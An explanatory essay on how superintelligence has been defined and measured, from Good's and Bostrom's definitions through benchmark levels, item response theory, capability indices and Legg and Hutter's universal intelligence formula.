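# Defining superintelligence as broad problem-solving capacity, and the objections to that definition

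## What superintelligence has been taken to mean

A superintelligence is an intellect far more capable than humans at nearly every kind of mental work. The word usually refers to a stage that artificial intelligence (AI) might reach some time after matching humans. People agree much less about what would put a machine at that stage. Suppose a machine outscores the best human experts on every test it has been given. It might count as superintelligent because of those scores, or because of how well it would do on problems nobody has posed yet, for which the scores are only evidence. This matters because most hopes and fears about superintelligence concern unposed problems, such as finding a cure where none exists or designing a better machine.

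The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design even better ones. In a passage quoted by the philosophers Müller and Cannon in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

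In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "superintelligence", which has since become standard, to mean an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. His *FAQ* (1998), posted to a mailing list, has "greatly outperforms" instead of "much smarter". Later writers usually quote his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which tentatively counts an intellect as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes another of Bostrom's wordings, that superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", and notes that Bostrom concedes its vagueness.

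### The parts of Bostrom's sentence

Almost every word in the 2014 sentence affects what counts as a superintelligence, beginning with "intellect". In 1998 Bostrom used that word to exclude companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he denied that they are intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. But he allowed that an ensemble of networked computers could be a superintelligence. So a superintelligence can have many parts, though they seem to need to work together closely enough to respond as one. By 2014 he listed "collective superintelligence" as a separate type, alongside types that excel in speed or in quality.

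Bostrom leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It could run on a digital computer or on cultured brain tissue, and the *FAQ* adds a human brain with extra circuitry. In the 2014 passage that Müller and Cannon reproduce, he grants that consciousness might matter greatly for some moral questions, but his own interest is in the causes and consequences of superintelligence. Good, by contrast, thought that memory and meaning would both need some physical embodiment in an ultraintelligent machine. This was a claim about how to build one, and his definition does not depend on it.

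The word "cognitive" excludes physical abilities such as weightlifting, but it is unclear what else it excludes. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) points out that picking out objects in a cluttered scene or grasping something with five fingers also takes intelligence, and that nobody has shown that such skills belong together with solving verbal puzzles. If they count as cognitive, a superintelligence must see and handle objects superbly; otherwise, it could be a brilliant theorist that handles objects badly.

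The phrase "virtually all domains of interest" accounts for most of what the definition excludes. Wilks observes that the definition needs many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. The word "virtually" allows some gaps, but the definition doesn't specify how many or which ones. At least one gap is unavoidable, because two competent tic-tac-toe players always draw, so no intellect can beat a careful child at the game. In *Superintelligent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) accepts optimal play as enough wherever nobody could do better. He adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real-world game might sabotage its opponent. So even the boundaries of a domain depend on which actions one treats as part of the game.

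Bostrom's "virtually" also rules out an inference that Good's definition allowed. Good wrote "all the intellectual activities", so the ability to design machines followed from his definition. Under "virtually all", a system might greatly exceed people almost everywhere but not in machine design. Anyone arguing for an intelligence explosion from Bostrom's wording therefore has to add skill at machine design as a separate premise.

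Definitions of superintelligence differ on which humans the machine must exceed. Good said any man however clever, and Bostrom in 1998 said the best brains. The 2014 definition says only "humans", which could mean typical ones. That would be a much lower bar, since a program might know far more law than most people and still lose every case to a good barrister. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets the bar higher than any of these, above what large groups of experts can do together.

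Bostrom attaches no number to the remaining phrase, "greatly exceeds", and one mind can exceed another in more than one way. The *FAQ* separates weak superintelligence, a human-like brain running at a higher speed, from strong superintelligence, which is also better in quality. Someone whose brain ran a thousand times faster than normal would get about six weeks of thinking time in a one-hour exam, and would presumably do far better than the other candidates. Without the time limit, an ordinary person with the same abilities and enough patience could hand in the same paper. Strong superintelligence is supposed to be different, just as no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human's. But a participant in a 1998 mailing-list thread, *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI*, questioned this too. If a computer can run the superintelligence, people could in principle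 work through the same computation step by step, and so do everything it does, given enough time and resources. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it shows that "exceeds" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how much time and equipment each side gets.

### Performance and capacity

"Performance" is the most troublesome word in Bostrom's sentence. A system's performance is what it scores on given tasks under given conditions. Its capacity is a lasting property that explains those scores and predicts how it will do on tasks it hasn't been tried on. People don't separate the two in everyday speech. Three examples help to show the difference: a pocket calculator, a chess program, and a versatile human adviser whom friends consult about a lease, a failing shop or a quarrel with a brother.

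A system's performance on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare systems, can differ from its capacity. Suppose a benchmark consists of 500 multiplications, with a point for each correct answer. A calculator scores 500, and so does a printed sheet listing the 500 answers. But the calculator can also solve a 501st multiplication, for which the sheet has no entry, so only the calculator has a capacity for arithmetic, though a very narrow one. Performance can also fall short of capacity. An adviser with a high fever may give terrible advice about a lease without having lost her judgment for good.

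Bostrom's definition refers to "performance", but most people who use it assume an underlying capacity, as he often does himself. In another passage of the 2014 book, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he notes that bats read sonar better than people do, calculators add better and chess programs play better chess. He says the profound issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". A substitute has to cope with any problem that arises, including ones no examiner anticipated. Good's phrase "can far surpass" also describes a capacity. The psychologist David Wechsler likewise defined human intelligence in 1958 as an "aggregate or global capacity" to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with one's environment, a definition the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) cite in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective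 on Artificial Superintelligence*.

A charitable reading of the 2014 sentence removes the mismatch. Exceeding human performance in a domain can mean that the machine would do better than humans on whichever of the domain's tasks it was set. The definition then concerns a capacity, but no finite list of results can establish that a machine meets it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn in particular against inferring broad capacities from excellent results on one type of task.

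Describing what a broad capacity is a capacity for requires two more terms, agent and environment. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings based on what it observes. Its environment is whatever it acts on and observes, together with the rules for how that responds. The chess program's environment is the board, the rules and an opponent; its actions are moves, and its observations are the opponent's replies. The calculator hardly counts as an agent, since it only returns a result when someone presses the keys. The adviser's environment includes landlords, courts, customers and the brother.

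A goal is a result that an agent's actions are meant to bring about. The chess program's programmers gave it the goal of winning, and that goal stays the same whatever the position on the board. The adviser usually starts from her friend's goal, but she can question it. If he wants to sue his brother, she may ask whether winning would be worth never speaking to his brother again.

The adviser can ask this because she has some idea of how the brother would take it. A world model is information in a system that is enough to predict how its environment will respond to actions. A chess program has an excellent model of the game but of nothing outside it, and Müller and Cannon note that such a program lacks even the information of what chess pieces look like. The adviser's model is far less exact but covers far more. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, combine some of these notions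 when they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Dominitz and Manski recall that Legg and Hutter offered this definition after remarking that "nobody really knows what intelligence is".

A machine with the adviser's range of abilities would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks, though people use the term loosely. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, complain that executives, researchers and activists all discuss AGI without seeming to agree on what it is. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), writers often use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably, which confuses readers. If the terms are kept distinct, a superintelligence is a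 machine that far outperforms the best advisers at nearly everything. The chess program is neither an AGI nor a superintelligence in the full sense, however badly it beats the world champion. Bostrom uses the term "domain-specific" superintelligence for such systems, and *AI as IA* (2025) gives Deep Blue, the computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example.

### What people ask of a definition

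Bostrom's definition doesn't mention goals or world models, which is why critics complain that it is too thin. A machine meets it by being capable enough, whatever its goals and whether or not it understands what it is dealing with. Two machines could both meet the definition and have little else in common, so we may learn nothing definite about a machine from knowing that it qualifies.

Bostrom left goals out of his definition of superintelligence on principle. He holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a definition that required a particular goal would exclude machines as capable as those it included.

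How serious the complaint is depends on what the definition is for. People want a definition of superintelligence to state what the thing is, to let them detect it, and to mark a point where something important changes. A definition can do one of these well and fail at the others. The legal age of adulthood, for example, can be checked with a birth certificate and marks the point where people gain new rights, but it doesn't explain what maturity is. "Able to run one's own life responsibly" roughly explains maturity, but a doorman couldn't use it to decide whom to admit.

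Bostrom's definition works best as a statement of what superintelligence is, at least on the capacity reading. It is a poor way to detect superintelligence, as readers noticed early. In the 1998 thread, someone imagined giving the definition to a philosopher in Roman times and asking him to devise a test for members of the mailing list, a task he would probably not know how to begin.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts detection first in its definition. To reach the top level, a machine must, among other things, outscore teams of human experts in every family of tasks in a set battery, by a suggested margin of two standard errors. Anyone with the battery could check that. But a standard error measures how sure one can be that a lead is real, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so with enough tasks a tiny lead would pass. The test therefore doesn't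 require performance that "greatly exceeds" that of humans, and it doesn't cover any domain that the battery omits.

The objection that the definition is too thin applies mainly to its remaining purpose, which is to mark a point where something changes. Good linked his definition to such a point, the start of the intelligence explosion, but the explosion was a prediction and not part of the definition. *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (2026) argues that benchmark results, though useful, cannot establish whether a system has passed into a different mode of cognition, and proposes looking for the change in the system's internal dynamics. The paper's physics is speculative, but one can accept its criticism of benchmarks without accepting the physics. Genewein and colleagues don't draw a sharp line. They treat intelligence as a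 continuum and require only that superintelligence be well above the human level. Yudkowsky does not object to the concept, but he expects many of the problems of making advanced AI safe to appear before a system is fully superintelligent. He recommends naming the particular property that causes each problem.

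## Definitions by test results, and how a capacity is inferred from them

Some researchers have tried to replace Bostrom's loose definition with one that anyone with the right tests could apply. They define a superintelligence as a machine that gets certain results on those tests. But a score is only evidence of a capacity, as the printed sheet of multiplication answers showed, so researchers have to infer the capacity from the score. Psychologists have long made the same inference about people who sit exams, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods.

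### Levels of performance

The best-known definition of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by breadth, which is either narrow or general, and by performance, which has five grades based on comparison with people.

| Level | What the system must do | A narrow system at this level |
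|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal or slightly beat an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | Reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | Reach the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly |
| Exceptional | Reach the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Outperform 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

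Morris and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as a general system at the Superhuman level. They compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, which for English prose means fluent, literate writers. They rate a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023 they judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, and so rated them Emerging AGI.

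Percentiles are ranks, so the scheme drops Bostrom's requirement that a superintelligence "greatly" exceed human performance. A program that narrowly beats the best human mathematician and one that proves in a minute what would take her a lifetime both outperform 100% of humans. But the scheme is strict about Deep Blue, placing it one level below the top even though it beat the world champion and *AI as IA* counts it as a superintelligence in its domain.

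Morris and colleagues say they are interested in what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally or whether anyone uses it. That sounds like a capacity, but their example of the image generator DALL-E 2 shows how much results depend on conditions. They rate it Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. In ordinary use it may be only Competent, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best pictures.

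The scheme is least specific about breadth. Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks a general system must master or what share of them, though they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), in 2025 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the two-way split between narrow and general and proposed five levels of generality, based on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters. Finer levels are an improvement, but someone still has to choose the tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Google DeepMind levels, finds that existing tests still miss part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

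Przemyslaw Chojecki goes further toward a usable test in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. The name refers to a scale that ranks civilizations by the energy they can extract. Chojecki divides a battery of tasks into families and gives the same tasks to the machine and to teams of human experts, under the same price caps and other constraints. For each family he computes a margin:

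margin = (a − h) / (s / √n)

Here a and h are the average scores of the machine and the experts, n is the number of tasks in the family, and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between them, a measure of how much the machine's lead varies. The machine counts as superhuman in a family if its margin is at least some published number, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage is then the share of families in which it passes:

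coverage = (families with a margin of at least 2) / (all families)

The top level requires coverage of at least 0.95, but it also requires the machine to pass in every family, which makes coverage 1. Chojecki says he keeps the lower figure only as a reminder. On its own, the 0.95 rule would let a machine fail in one family out of twenty, which is a fair reading of Bostrom's "virtually all".

Under this formula, a machine with a tiny lead can pass if the battery is large enough. Suppose the machine leads by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and s is 0.2. With 25 tasks the margin is 0.5 and the machine fails, but with 400 tasks and the same lead the margin is 2 and it passes. An easy fix is to divide the lead by s alone, which gives 0.1 in both cases. A threshold on that quotient would test the size of the lead.

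Chojecki adds conditions unrelated to beating experts. One is that, in at least 80% of families, the machine's returns from improving itself must not be diminishing. This makes the rapid self-improvement that Good predicted part of the definition, so a machine that outscored everyone at everything could still fall short because it had stopped getting better. Chojecki also proves that, under certain conditions, a system two levels below the top will reach the top in finite time. One condition is that its margin over the experts keeps growing at some minimum rate until it is large enough, which assumes most of what a skeptic would dispute.

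### Who picks the tasks

A machine's score is only as general as the tasks tested, and the people announcing the score have often chosen those tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes this objection to definitions of AGI as whatever matches or exceeds people at "most" cognitive tasks. Such definitions leave open which tasks and which people to use, and how much effort and access each side gets. Someone who wants to claim success can decide all of this after seeing the results and leave out whatever the machine does badly.

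Enthusiasts often claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. To show how much the verdict depends on the definition, Aguilera Briones checked this claim against several families of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the performance-based definition. It did not hold under definitions that require a structured range of abilities, a balanced psychological profile or skill at learning new things, and the economic definitions gave no clear verdict without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates the problem without measuring its extent. Still, the charge seems right for definitions that name no tasks. It has less force against Morris and colleagues, who make breadth a requirement, and against Chojecki,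 who wants the test battery and thresholds fixed in advance.

Aguilera Briones also gives the best defense of performance definitions. If a system does expert-level work across a wide range of paid cognitive jobs, asking whether it is also "general" in some further sense looks like metaphysics obscuring an obvious fact. Aguilera Briones replies that the party making the claim still chooses the tasks. But that reply is too quick if the tasks are most of the paid work in an economy, because millions of customers, rather than any AI company, choose that work for their own reasons and keep changing it. A machine that kept up with them for several years would have faced many problems its designers never anticipated.

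The defense therefore works fairly well for AGI, which only has to do what people do, but it is much weaker for superintelligence. People get paid for work that people can do, so the paid economy contains few tasks far beyond the best experts. A machine could do all of that work at expert level, at a hundredth of the price, without doing it much better than the best experts. Whether its speed and low cost would make it a superintelligence again depends on what "exceeds" means.

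*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) gives a system several batteries for each family of tasks and counts only the worst result, so a company gains nothing by showing off its best one. The result still depends on who chooses the batteries, and a single badly made one could give a capable system a low score. Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. To show that a system falls short of some level, a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If determined testers keep looking and fail to find any, that is better evidence of breadth than a high score on a list that the company knew beforehand.

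### From scores to abilities

Even when a list of tasks is chosen honestly, the score depends on how many of them are easy and how many are hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, illustrate this with the language model Llama-3.1-405B, which correctly answered 62% of about 3,800 questions that depend mainly on knowledge of natural science. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times each would lower its average to below 40% without any change in the model.

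José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who worked on that study, had named the distinction behind it in the title of a 2017 article, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence: from task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement*. Task-oriented evaluation reports how well a system does on a given set of tasks. Ability-oriented evaluation uses the results to estimate a property of the system that would stay the same if the tasks changed. Task-oriented evaluation is usually enough for a chess program, which we want only to play chess. It isn't enough for something like the versatile adviser, because nobody can list in advance the problems her friends will bring her.

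Ability-oriented evaluation needs some way to separate how good the system is from how hard the tasks are. The standard tool is item response theory, a group of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. An item is a single question. The simplest version gives each test-taker one number for ability and each item one number for difficulty, on the same scale, and then says that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

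The test-taker's chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, rises toward 100% as ability increases above difficulty, and falls toward zero as ability drops below it.

An easy test can hide a difference in ability that a harder test shows clearly. For example, a system with ability 1 succeeds on about 95% of items of difficulty −2, and a system with ability 2 succeeds on about 98%. On twenty such items, their expected scores differ by less than one correct answer, which chance can easily obscure. On items of difficulty 1.5, the two systems succeed about 38% and 62% of the time, so their expected scores on twenty items differ by about five.

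At the start, nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in the formula, so researchers estimate both from test results. They give many items to many test-takers, and a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Once the difficulties are known, researchers can calculate a new system's ability from its score. For example, a system that gets 62% on items of difficulty 1.5 has odds of success of about 1.6 to 1. The natural logarithm of that is about 0.5, so its ability is about 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. We can then test the prediction that it will get about 27% on unseen items of difficulty 3.

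That prediction is what makes ability more than a restatement of the score, since it can turn out wrong. The formula implies that a system which does well on hard items will do even better on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues note that language models may solve very challenging college-level mathematics problems and still stumble on some basic arithmetic. If that happens often, no single number on this scale describes the system. (Whether one number could ever describe a general capacity is a question for later.)

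When a machine gets every item on a test right, the formula sets no upper limit on the estimate of its ability. An ability of 5 fits that result well, 10 fits it better, and 100 better still. We can infer from a perfect score that the machine is probably above some level, but not how far above. This is awkward for a definition that uses the phrase "greatly exceeds", because the test can no longer measure the size of the lead.

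This happens quickly to real tests. Tier 4 is the most difficult part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research organization Epoch AI. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The revision means the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but it doesn't explain a rise of that size. The models became much better at such problems, and Tier 4 is now of little use for determining which of the best models is better, or by how much.

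### Many benchmarks on one scale

If tests wear out within a year or two, comparing systems over longer periods requires some way of joining old tests to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. They adapt item response theory by treating a whole benchmark somewhat like a single item:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

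Each AI model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The slope reflects how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores rise sharply once models reach that difficulty. With a slope of 1, the formula is the same as the one for single items.

We can put benchmarks on the same scale because some models have been tested on more than one. Suppose all slopes are 1, and we set the difficulty of an old benchmark at 0. An old model scores 88% on it, so its capability is about 2. The same model scores 27% on a newer benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 3. A new model scores 73% on the newer benchmark, so its capability is about 4. It scores 27% on the latest benchmark, whose difficulty must then be about 5. We can also predict results for tests that nobody has run. The old model should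 score about 5% on the latest benchmark, and the new model about 98% on the oldest. With enough such links, we can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores and excluding any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Many sets of numbers fit equally well, because shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change any prediction, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit, as with temperature. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI (November 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is 24 points above GPT-5, compared with the 20 points between GPT-5 and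 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

There is good evidence that these numbers reflect more than performance on the benchmarks used to calculate them. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with separate data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time people need for them. The estimates accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%.

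Other results show that a single scale leaves out models' particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and worse than predicted on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't really capture what a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. They also warn that they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly every model was still scoring close to zero on them. The formula can't distinguish a very hard test from an impossibly hard one when every model fails both, or separate very able systems when they all get everything right.

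The index has a more basic limitation as a way to define superintelligence. Ho and colleagues fitted it only to AI models, so the scale includes no human score for comparison. A score of 174 shows that a model is ahead of other models. To find out whether it is also ahead of the best human experts, and by how much, researchers would have to give those experts the same tests.

### Predicting results on new tasks

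Item response theory and the Epoch index both place a system relative to the other systems and tests in the data, so old scores may change when a new generation of models is added. Zhou and colleagues wanted a stable scale, and their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), starts from the tasks. It rates them on 18 scales, most of which cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modeling other people's minds, or areas of knowledge, such as natural science. A written guide explains what each level from 0 to "5 or above" demands. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved may be level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

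In the version published in *Nature* under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), the battery has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. The language model GPT-4o rated every question on all 18 scales, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher, and fitted an S-shaped curve. A model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science was 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions would sharply lower its average score but would not change that figure.

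Two of the 18 scales and one extra measure cover features that make a question harder or easier without changing the ability it requires. A multiple-choice question is easier to guess, and a familiar one may be in the model's training data, in which case the model can recall the answer. (Chollet's broader worry, that enough training can produce skill at almost anything, is covered with his own definition.) Length also matters. A system that gets each simple sum right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though no individual sum is harder.

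The ratings show that benchmarks often don't measure what their makers say they do. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning depended on knowledge of applied and social science. A test of medical calculation mostly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text. The method also helps explain why researchers disagree so much about whether AI can reason. On two sets of problems that supposedly test mathematical reasoning, one small model got 90.5% on the school-level set and 13.3% on the Olympiad set. Its estimated abilities were between 4 and 5 on the three reasoning scales. The school problems demand about 2 or less on these scales, and the Olympiad problems about 4 and sometimes 5, so both scores are roughly what one would expect.

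In a harder test of the method, the researchers used it to predict success on questions they had held back. For each language model, they trained a simple program to forecast from a question's ratings whether the model would get it right. They compared this program with one that used only the question's words and with a second language model trained for the same job. The table gives the chance that a forecaster ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5, as would using the model's average score for every question.

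| Forecast based on | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| A trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| The words in the question | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings had no advantage over the trained language model. They did better than the model as the questions became less familiar, as one would expect if they capture something about the abilities involved and not just surface features of the text. Forecasts based on the words did no better than guessing on new benchmarks. The probabilities predicted from the ratings were off by only about four percentage points on average for new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives a more favorable figure in its summary, about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest number in the study is GPT-4o's 0.88 on familiar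 tasks, which measures ranking, not accuracy, and falls to 0.85 on new tasks.

These results support the inference from scores to abilities, at least for tasks similar to those tested. But they are worst for the most capable models, which matter most to a theory of superintelligence. For GPT-4o, the figure was still 0.83 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, it dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a shortage of very hard questions, which meant the best models failed too rarely to provide much evidence about their limits.

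### Tasks unlike the tests

A "new benchmark" in this study is much like the others. All of them consist of written questions that people made up and whose answers people know, and the researchers collected most of the benchmarks from AI conferences in a single year. The battery leaves out images and robotics, hardly tests navigation, and has only about 300 questions that mainly test the understanding of other minds. High scores on all of it would be weak evidence that a machine could run a factory or settle a family quarrel.

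The scales also become less reliable near the top. Since the highest level is "5 or above" and few questions reach it, any ability estimate beyond 5 depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Zhou and colleagues constrain that curve by assuming that every model would fail completely at level 20, and they give this assumption as much weight as all the real results together. This probably distorts the estimates little for models in the middle of the range, but the estimate for a machine that succeeded at everything on the scale would mostly reflect the assumption. Zhou and colleagues propose adding levels 5 to 10 later, but someone would have to write questions that hard and know how to grade them.

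In some fields, researchers can keep measuring a machine after it has passed the best experts. A computer can check a proof that no person could have found, and a clinical trial can show that a drug works even if nobody understands why. It is much less clear how researchers would grade political judgment or marriage advice that was better than any person's. Experts might mistake a brilliant answer for a foolish one, and the results could take decades to come in. Since Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains of interest, it includes many where nobody knows how to measure performance beyond the human level.

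Exams for people have this problem too. A medical student's exams don't cover most of the patients she will treat, but we trust them because we know how earlier students with similar marks turned out as doctors, and her mind works much like theirs. A new kind of machine has no such record, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the patterns researchers find among the abilities of AI models can change within months as new models appear. The comparison with exams therefore justifies some trust in the inference, but less than we give the student. To justify more, researchers would have to publish forecasts for tasks that differ more and more from the tests, and check at what point the forecasts stop being accurate.

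Morris and colleagues suggest that once a system passes most of a broad and growing benchmark, any failures that testers haven't found are probably too specialized or unusual to matter in practice. This is a sensible working rule for AGI, since the work we want from it is mostly work that people already do and can turn into tests. But people hope a superintelligence will solve problems that are unusual by nature, such as curing a disease that no one has been able to cure, and testers can't write the answers to those problems in advance.

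## Capacity as success across all computable tasks

Every test described so far covers a list of tasks that somebody chose. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid this by counting every task that a computer could set. Their measure is the most exact version of the idea that intelligence is a broad capacity. It gives a mathematical form to each part of their informal definition, which equates an agent's intelligence with its "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

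### Agents, environments and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as it can. The reward can depend on anything, such as winning a game or keeping a shop in business, so the model covers a wide range of tasks. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that an agent understands instructions. Dog trainers use treats for the same reason.

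In one of their examples, a machine repeatedly tosses two coins and rewards the agent for each correct guess of the number of heads. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess one in every round. If the coins strongly favor heads, two is the better guess. The agent doesn't know beforehand which coins it faces, so to do well with both kinds, it has to learn the bias from the results and adjust its guess.

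Which of two agents is better can depend on how patient we are. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. The explorer is behind after 100 rounds, with 36 against 90, but ahead after 1,000, with 936 against 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a level of patience by admitting only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The environment then determines how much early and late success count, and an agent's expected total in any environment lies between 0 and 1.

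The "wide range" consists of every such environment that is computable, meaning that a program could calculate the probability of each response. These environments can involve chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics are computable in this sense, so the range should include the world we live in.

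### The formula

An agent's score is the sum of its results in all these environments, with a weight on each:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of environments just described. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

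K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of random digits usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so the definition has to fix one, called the reference machine.

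The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to infinity. But Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have observed. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 next. We consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. The weights ensure that, on average, agents benefit from reasoning this way.

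Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be about 0.125, 0.031 and 0.001. An agent that earns full reward in A and nothing elsewhere scores 0.125. An agent that earns full reward in B and C but nothing in A scores about 0.032, though it succeeds in twice as many environments.

Legg and Hutter test the full formula on agents whose correct ranking seems obvious. Deep Blue scores very low because it performs extremely well in one fairly complex environment but is useless in nearly all others. A crude learning program scores higher. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and 90% of the time it repeats whichever action has brought the most reward. This lets it exploit some regularity in a great many environments.

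The crude program fails at a game that rewards it only for doing the opposite of what it did last time, because its table doesn't include its previous action. A version with a longer memory therefore ranks higher. Both versions do badly in a game about a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward now, while climbing earns nothing now but much more on the next turn. An agent that looks two steps ahead will climb, so it ranks higher still. Nobody knows where people would rank. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning programs, since so much of the brain specializes in handling information from human senses. This is a serious gap in a definition of superintelligence, because we can't say what it takes to exceed an unknown human score.

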